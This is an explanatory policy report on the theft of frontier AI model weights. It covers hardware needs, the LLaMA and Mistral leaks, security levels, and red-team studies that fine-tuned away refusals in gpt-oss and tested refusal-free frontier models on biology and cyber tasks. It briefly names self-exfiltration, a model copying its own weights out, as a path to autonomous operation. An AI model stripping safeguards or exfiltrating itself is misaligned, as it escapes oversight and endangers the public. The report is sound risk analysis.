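# After AI model weights are stolen: comparing the threat pathways and the cooperative measures against them

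## What stolen weights give a thief and what the thief still needs

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent and sell access over the internet, so customers send requests and receive answers but never get a copy of the model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the company, but still needs suitable computers.

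The stakes are highest for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. How much harm follows a theft depends partly on who the thief is, how much hardware the model needs, and how soon anyone can download an equally capable model for free.

### What is in the file

An Israeli news report, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), describes weights as the numerical parameters that encode the abilities an AI system acquired in training. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of weights. The model then produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training is the long search for weights that make these predictions good. After training, the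 weights stay fixed, and running the model, called inference, only reads them.

Companies spend billions of dollars finding these numbers, according to ynet, but copying them costs a thief almost nothing. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. The owner's model keeps answering customers throughout, and the original weights stay in place, so the developer can tell that a copy was taken only from access records or network logs.

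A developer can cut off unauthorized access to its model, but it cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts, from the company's disclosures, an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them send requests to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the contractors never had the weights, only a way to query the models that the company could shut off. It has no such control over a file on a thief's disk. Even if the police seize the disk, they cannot establish that it held the only copy, and nobody can verify a thief's promise to delete the file.

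### What the file lacks

Developers limit misuse partly by training the model to refuse harmful requests and partly through safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and a thief can try to remove them by retraining the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but filters that block requests cover more in Fable 5. In August 2026, Fable 5 was generally available and Mythos 5 was available by invitation only, so a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would also have had Mythos 5.

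To run the model, the thief needs serving software, which loads the weights onto chips, feeds text through them and handles many requests at once. Good serving software for open-weight models (models whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download) is free, but it may not support a closed model with an unusual design. In that case the thief also needs the tokenizer, the small file that maps text to tokens, and a description of how the layers connect. The shapes of the weight tables reveal much of the design, so lacking these is probably a delay for experienced engineers and a serious obstacle for amateurs.

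A thief also needs the tools around the model. A commercial AI agent that writes software or searches the web combines a model with a good deal of ordinary code, which passes files to the model, runs its commands and keeps track of what it has already done. A thief can write a substitute or use a free one, but might not get the same results. Published scores can include the effect of this code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites index scores for two closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that the index rated them "as deployed systems with fallbacks". These scores measure the whole product, and the weights alone might do somewhat better or worse.

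A thief who steals weights usually lacks the training data and training code too. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the data and code needed to replicate the model. Developers who release their weights mostly keep the rest. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. So a thief who takes only the weights is in about the same position as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, able to run and alter the model but not to repeat its training. The developer keeps most of the algorithmic insights, which are the methods and know-how used to build the model.

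Finally, the thief has only one version of the model. The developer keeps fixing faults and training successors, but the thief would have to steal again to get those improvements. The thief can train the model further, but has to supply the data, the skill and a lot more hardware than inference requires.

### The minimum hardware

The size of the weights determines the minimum hardware a thief must own or rent. The memory they take up is the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. Developers often use two bytes per parameter to train a model and one to serve it. Rounding the numbers further, to half a byte, saves more memory but lowers the model's quality somewhat.

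Closed developers do not publish the sizes of their frontier models, but large open-weight models give a sense of the range. Willison (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. The last column below assumes servers with eight chips, each with 141 GB of memory, the same as Nvidia's H200.

| Model | Parameters | At 2 bytes | At 1 byte | At half a byte | Servers at 1 byte |
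|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB | 1 to load it, 2 to use it |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 3 |

In the first row, eight chips of 141 GB hold 1,128 GB, or about 1.13 TB. A trillion parameters at one byte each take 1,000 GB, which leaves 128 GB across the server, or 16 GB per chip. That space must hold everything else, including the serving software's buffers and the intermediate results the model keeps for every token of every conversation in progress. Those results quickly take up more memory when an agent works through long documents or a large body of code. One server can therefore load the model but is not much use for running it. Two servers hold 2,256 GB and leave 1,256 GB of working memory, but they need a fast link between them because the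 chips must exchange results for every token. At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes 500 GB and runs comfortably on one server.

Memory is more of a constraint than arithmetic, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to a listing that puts Amazon's open-weight model Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active for any one token. The chips do only as much arithmetic per token as a 55-billion-parameter model would need, but they have to hold all 1.1 trillion parameters in memory because the next token may use different ones.

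The thief can rent instead of buying any of this. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, two servers with sixteen chips in total cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year if they run around the clock. Each additional dollar per chip-hour adds about $140,000 a year. A criminal group with a good income can afford that, and for a government the amount is negligible.

The sum covers a single running copy, which can handle only a limited number of conversations at once. A thief who wants thousands of agents working in parallel needs many such pairs of servers. A hundred pairs would cost about $42 million a year at the same price, and a cloud company would find a customer of that size harder to overlook. The minimum keeps out casual thieves. For other thieves, the amount of compute (chips and running time) they have beyond that minimum limits the damage they can do.

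### How long the copy stays ahead

A model is worth stealing only while it can do things that free models cannot. Its value to a thief therefore depends on its lead over open weights, the time by which a closed model is ahead of the best open-weight one. Raschka measures this lead by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model, using an index that puts models of different dates on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lead was about three months.

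Suppose a thief had copied Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day it reached that score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By this measure, the thief would have had a more capable model than anyone could download for 64 days. After that, the stolen model would have been an expensive equivalent of one available for free.

A thief who stole the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, would have an advantage until an open-weight model matched its score of 368 points. How long that would take is unknown, and past lags are the only guide. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. The gap also grows by a day for every day without a new open release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days in early November to 93 by December. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, trails by 177 days, but this matters little to a thief, whose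 advantage ends when an open model from any country catches up.

Other measures give somewhat longer leads. Mozilla reports an average lead of about four months on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Its own estimate, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months.

Cybersecurity is the most important exception here because it is one of the abilities a thief is most likely to want. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released, so the gap may have narrowed since. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* suggests a smaller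 gap, calling GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, but this is an opinion offered without measurements, and Barry's finding is better evidence.

All of these figures probably understate what the most ambitious thief could gain. They measure from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anyone who steals a model before its release gets the public lead plus however long the developer had kept it internal. An index built from many tests can also miss a single valuable ability. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 2 December warning from the US National Security Agency that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the cryptographic systems that protect data. A thief could steal such a discovery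 separately from the weights, perhaps in a document far smaller than a terabyte. But if a model produced the discovery, a thief who has that model might be able to use it to reproduce the discovery.

### Who could take the weights now

The usual yardstick for protection comes from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. Its scale rates a developer by the most capable attacker it can withstand:

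- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional hackers who make a modest, opportunistic attempt.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and many insiders.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state hacking services.
- SL5 stops those same services when the theft is a top priority for them.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that place both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who has examined security at both companies and used to work for the National Security Council, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She recommends isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic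 Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). These measures could all slow the companies' research, which helps explain why they have not gone further. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require more of the companies.

Anthropic disputed the characterisation, saying that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise grade, since an outside assessor can miss both defences and weaknesses. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already conceded that the company's protections do not cover two kinds of attacker, as both Faisal and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recount. These are sophisticated insiders and states that string together zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's makers do not yet know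 about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the bar of protecting against them. Because SL3 does not reliably stop a state thief, it hardly matters for that threat whether the two companies are exactly at SL3 or slightly below it.

Anthropic also expects model weights to become harder to protect. New computing capacity comes from more providers, some less secure than others, and AI improves attackers' abilities faster than it improves defences. The company has also tightened customer checks and made distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) more difficult, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

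No company appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a current frontier model's weights, and the known breaches did not involve stolen weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two of these breaches. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026, there was an intrusion at Anthropic, but the company says nobody accessed any weights. Faisal, Mehta and ynet all discuss weight theft as a possibility and mention no actual cases. The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it would be for physical objects, because a competent thief copies the weights, leaves the original in place and has good reason to keep quiet. A victim that discovers the theft may also prefer not to disclose it.

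### Four pathways and four yardsticks

After a theft, events can take four routes. They differ a good deal in what they demand beyond the file itself.

| Pathway | What happens | What it takes beyond the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the thief | The thief runs the model for its own harmful or strategic ends | Chips and serving software, in proportion to the size of the operation |
| Reverse engineering | The thief studies the model to learn how to build or improve others | Skilled researchers, and compute to train whatever they design |
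| Onward proliferation | The weights pass to others by sale, gift, second theft or publication | Storage and a connection; each recipient who wants to run the model finds its own chips |
| Autonomous operation | A model runs and sustains itself outside anyone's control | Chips that the model itself has to obtain and keep |

One theft can lead down several of these routes. A state service might run the model for its own operations, have its engineers study it, and then lose a copy to a second thief. Autonomous operation may not need a human thief, since a model could copy its own weights out of its developer's systems (self-exfiltration).

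This report compares the pathways on four measures, including likelihood and time until harm. Likelihood is the chance that a pathway follows, given that the weights have been stolen. It depends on the thief, since a spy agency has little reason to publish the weights, while an activist may have stolen them only to do that. Time until harm matters because the stolen model's lead over open-weight models is temporary. If an equally capable model will be freely available in a few months, the theft adds little to a plan that needs a year of preparation, unless the thief wanted knowledge that keeps its value.

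The scale of harm counts only what the theft adds, so it excludes damage a criminal could have done with GLM-5.3. The last criterion is whether anyone can stop the harm once it has begun. The thief's need for chips helps defenders here, because a thief who rents servers depends on a company that can switch them off, and one who owns them needs a supply of power and replacement parts. Stored copies of the weights don't depend on any of this. Once they are on enough disks in enough countries, defenders can still go after particular users but cannot withdraw the model.

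## The LLaMA and Mistral leaks: how weights spread once they are public

Meta's LLaMA models leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. In both cases, someone who had received the files legitimately put them where anyone could download them. The leaks are still a good guide to how stolen weights would spread if published, because a public copy spreads the same way however it first got out.

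### LLaMA: seven days to leak, seven more to reach a laptop

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. The New York Times (2023) reported that 4,000 outside researchers received LLaMA, and Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests.

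On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of all four models on the message board 4chan. A torrent splits a large file into pieces that downloaders fetch from one another, so it needs no central server, and anyone who finishes downloading can supply others. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin, but The Verge reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) that an engineer had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched.

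Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn (2023), started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. The pieces that had already arrived included the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked and was much faster than the torrent. Presser publicised the link, and Meta switched it off within two hours. Presser then copied the models to Cloudflare, a hosting company whose storage service charged nothing for downloads, and had a replacement running after 90 minutes' work. According to *llama-dl*, Presser's page for the download script on the code-hosting site GitHub, the four models totalled 235 gigabytes and took 98 minutes to download.

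| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta offers LLaMA to approved researchers | 7 before |
| 3 March | Torrent appears on 4chan | 0 |
| By 6 March | Presser's mirror offers direct downloads | 3 or fewer |
| By 8 March | Meta is asking websites to remove copies | 5 or fewer |
| 10 March | Free software runs the smaller models on a laptop | 7 |
| 12 March | A hobbyist runs the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi | 9 |
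| 13 March | Another runs LLaMA on a phone; Stanford releases Alpaca | 10 |
| 20 March | Meta sends GitHub a copyright notice | 17 |
| 30 March | A group of universities announces Vicuna | 27 |

On 8 March, Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA. Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook. It rounded the weights to about half a byte each, which shrank the 13-billion-parameter model from roughly 26 gigabytes to just under 8. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7B model that night and the 13B model the next morning. Biderman had been talking about the largest version, which most laptops still could not hold. But the smaller versions were useful too,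 since Meta had reported that the 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

The first phone version took 26 seconds to produce each token. By early May, people were getting five tokens a second from the same type of phone, about 130 times faster. The five-token figure comes from a Google researcher's leaked memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

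### Derived models

Meta trained LLaMA only to continue the text a user typed. Stanford researchers trained it further to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. According to *Runaway LLaMA* (2023), they withheld Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta, but this did little to slow others down. Eric Wang, a developer, published code that could do similar training in hours on a single gaming graphics card.

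Wang's code used low-rank adaptation. Ordinary retraining can change every number in a table of weights, whereas low-rank adaptation leaves the table unchanged and learns a correction, stored as two thin tables whose product has the same shape as the original. A table with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns holds 26.2 million numbers. Two thin tables of 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120 hold 81,920 in total, 1/320 as many. Because the correction is a small separate file with none of Meta's weights in it, people could publish their improvements without publishing LLaMA, and anyone who had the leaked files could apply them.

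Within a month of the leak, outsiders had turned the raw LLaMA model into a usable chatbot, Vicuna-13B, by training it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. This cost about $300. In a comparison that Willison reproduced, OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the answers of several models, with ChatGPT's set at 100%. LLaMA-13B scored 68%, Alpaca-13B 76% and Vicuna-13B 92%. Using one chatbot to grade others is a rough method, and the Google memo called it suspect but agreed that Vicuna was materially better than its predecessors.

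### Mistral's customer

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. An anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* (2024) describes speculation that the model was Mistral's, because it used Mistral's prompt format and "miqu" might have stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantizing means rounding weights to save memory). Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately.

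On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The files were a rounded, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and finished about four months earlier. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish note that Mistral had shared the full model with several business partners so they could develop applications.

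Mensch commented under the post that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not demand the model's removal. Mistral appeared to have no plans to take the model down, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* (2024), although the model equalled or beat the company's best open-weight model in most early tests. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)* (2024), one user asked for the model's removal out of respect for Mistral. Others replied that they would upload it again or put it on a torrent.

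### What the takedowns achieved

Within a week of the leak, Meta was requesting the removal of copies, and Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was warning users not to upload the weights, as Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023). On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice that named one repository, Presser's llama-dl. The firm alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories.

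This had less effect than one might expect from the number, because Presser's repository held a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. Removing it and its copies made the weights less convenient to download, but it did not affect the torrent or the files of people who had downloaded LLaMA in the previous 17 days. The legal basis was also uncertain, because nobody had settled whether copyright covers model weights. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that a user can contest a removal, after which GitHub restores the material in 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. The llama-dl page seems to have come back, though it is unclear when or how.

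Takedowns had more effect on people with something to lose. A company that built a product on leaked weights would have been an easy target for a lawsuit, and even Stanford, which had announced Alpaca and put a chatbot online, withheld the trained weights while it talked to Meta. Individuals had much less to fear, and the Google memo mentions "the impracticality of prosecuting individuals". Meta could probably have identified the leaker from the personal link in the torrent. That might have deterred future leakers, but it would not have recovered the copies already made.

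The same pattern held in 2026, when Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that makes a tool for stripping trained refusals out of open-weight models. The project removed its altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, but it could not remove copies that other people held.

Neither company did all it could to stop its leaked weights from spreading. Meta said it would go on sharing its research despite the leak, as Fortune reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). The Google memo called Meta the "one clear winner", since outsiders were improving its models for free. Mistral had lost an old model and gained some flattering publicity. Websites mostly wait for an owner to complain before they remove anything, so Hugging Face had little reason to delete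 a popular model when its owner was joking about the leak.

A more determined owner would still have had trouble finding every copy. Rounding the weights changes the file, so a website that scans for exact duplicates will miss the rounded version. Retraining also changes the model's behaviour, and anyone can give the result a new name. Alpaca's and Vicuna's makers were open about using LLaMA, but people could only guess at Miqu's origin until Mensch confirmed it. Miqu's watermark was a form of model fingerprint, one of the cooperative measures discussed later. It could have helped Mistral recognise the model but not get it back.

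### Predicted and documented misuse

Many people expected the LLaMA leak to cause harm quickly. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Willison worried about automated romance scams, fake news and, most of all, automated radicalisation. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* (2023) suggested that, with some retraining, the model might give instructions for making explosives or write malware.

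The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were sceptical. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), they pointed out that slightly weaker models had been free for years, and said they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. Criminals might have been using the models unnoticed, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought this unlikely because many less malicious misuses had come to light, such as students' essays and a news site's error-filled financial advice.

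They argued that producing text had never been the hard part. Propagandists can already invent lies easily, and a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. They also proposed that people rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months.

Three months after the leak, there were few reported examples of misuse. On 6 June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticise the release, so they had reason to look for such examples. Apart from the senators' own comparisons, the letter, in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), gives two. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn its Alpaca chatbot because it gave false and troubling answers. *Runaway LLaMA* adds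 a chatbot on the messaging service Discord that users had prompted to produce hate speech. It is doubtful that even this chatbot resulted from the leak, because its maker said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

For those months, the public evidence favours Kapoor and Narayanan, but their case against hidden misuse is weaker. A teacher can question a student about a suspicious essay, while someone who receives a phishing email cannot tell which program wrote it. OpenAI can search its own records for abuse of ChatGPT, but a model run on a private laptop leaves no records with any company.

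Criminals also already had access to ChatGPT, which was more capable than LLaMA and much easier to use. The senators listed malware, phishing and fraud that people had carried out with it. ChatGPT refused some requests that LLaMA accepted, including one for a letter in which the writer poses as someone's son and asks for money. But a swindler could write that letter without help, so the leak probably added little to what criminals could do.

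### How far the cases apply to a frontier model

LLaMA was a weak model by the standards of 2026. Presser judged its largest version close to GPT-3, which dates from 2020. In November 2026 Willison ran a free 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.8, on a laptop and had it interpret the raw weights of another model. The quiet three months after the LLaMA leak are therefore poor evidence about what would follow the release of a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

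The leaks also cannot show how often a thief would publish stolen weights. They became famous because the leakers published the weights, and a spy who quietly copied LLaMA in the same week would not appear in this history. Both leakers also had lawful access, as did thousands of other people in Meta's case. If each of 4,000 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be 98%. OpenAI and Anthropic do not send their best weights to customers, so this kind of leak is much less likely for them.

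Hardware is the other big difference. At half a byte per parameter, the largest LLaMA takes up about 33 gigabytes, while Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the earlier hardware comparison, takes up 1,400. Downloading a file that size is easy enough, taking just under ten hours at the speed Presser recorded. Running it takes servers that hobbyists do not have, and rounding the weights, which put LLaMA on laptops within a week, would not make up for a model more than forty times larger. A leaked frontier model could thus end up on thousands of disks, but only companies, governments and well-funded criminals could run it. Any of them could sell access to everyone else, but such a service needs a data centre and paying customers, which makes it much easier to shut down than a torrent.

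## Misuse by thieves: tests of models without safeguards

The LLaMA leak did little visible harm, but LLaMA was a weak model that Meta had never trained to refuse anything. A thief who copies a current frontier model gets a much more capable one, and its refusals cost little to remove. How much harm this adds depends on what the model can do without safeguards and whether the thief lacked that kind of help.

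### What a theft removes

A thief who runs the weights on other machines escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. But the stolen model still has its trained refusals and any gaps in knowledge that the developer created by keeping dangerous material out of its training.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Gone |
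| Monitoring of use | Developer's logs and staff | Gone |
| Account bans and customer checks | Developer's sign-up system | Gone |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present until the thief trains them away |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Present, but the thief can add data or let the model search the web |

Someone who has a model's weights can often remove its trained refusals. Researchers have cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1% for less than $200, and others have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes a broader test, in which Waterloo engineers and the non-profit group FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried.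 The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that the defences developers can now add to the weights also typically fail against someone able to alter the model.

Refusals in closed models are unlikely to survive retraining much better. Developers of these models expect to keep the weights and can rely on filters, so they have less reason to make refusals that last through retraining.

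### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, a team at the company tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it to be as harmful as they could in biology and cybersecurity. A thief with stolen weights would be in the same position as such an attacker.

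OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had good engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on chip time, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They also used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and scored about as well as before on general tests.

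The specialised training came next. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. For biology, the model practised answering expert questions with a web browser and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

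The team compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

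The biology training partly worked. On a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The altered model was one point ahead of o3 on one of the team's four biology tests and behind on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.

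The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, and none got through any of them without hints. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor time management, mistakes in using tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from gaps in security knowledge.

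According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

This conclusion applies only to gpt-oss, but two of the findings probably apply to stolen models too. First, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so a thief might get most of a model's biology capability without a million-dollar training run. Second, OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that reduction. A cut of that size seems to remove little capability that a thief would need to restore.

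The tests may have understated what a patient attacker could do because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, their training dataset was fairly small and their software tools were simple. They also gave no harmful training to the open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so the comparison overstates gpt-oss's relative danger.

### Stronger models in 2026

Less than a year after gpt-oss failed to reach the High level, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

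No published study from 2026 seems to repeat the whole gpt-oss exercise on a model of this strength. The closest in biology is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which tested several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship. One version, called "railfree", had neither filters nor trained refusals on biology. SecureBio did not further train the model to cause harm, so its results show what a thief would have after only removing the refusals.

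The versions scored around 61% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with 21.6% for experts. The railfree version could also rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, sometimes with better results than the originals. It scored 69.8% on a test of getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

SecureBio also found that an early version with its filters switched off refused only 2.1% of the requests in the screening test. Previous OpenAI models in the same condition had refused all of them, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that did too. A thief who had copied the early weights would have had almost no refusals to remove for this task, and one who had found the railfree version would have had none.

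Free models also do well on biology questions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on a molecular biology test where a score of 33% beats the median expert. All 13 scored above 33%, and the best, Kimi K3, scored 59.3%. The virology test has different questions, so comparing scores across the two tests doesn't show how far ahead GPT-6.2 Astra is. But these results suggest that someone who only wants answers to hard biology questions has little need to steal a model.

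The evidence that theft would add something is better in cybersecurity. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with leading closed American models whose outside safeguards the testers had switched off. In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. In another, they had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

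| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The gap between the columns is roughly the advantage a thief would have had that month over someone who waited for the free model. That advantage may not last long. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of a set of long hacking scenarios built by the security company Irregular. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months.

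The simulated network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply more to weakly protected businesses than to banks. But current models also find flaws in real software. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model, built to refuse security researchers less often, led to a fix from Google. OpenAI also identified serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system and a widely used database. It reported these flaws to the people who could repair them, whereas a thief would exploit them secretly.

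### Novices in a laboratory

A model can answer a virologist's exam questions without being much use to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

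Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. On molecular cloning, which involves joining pieces of DNA, the models often gave people the wrong sequences or reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

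So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from every task and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

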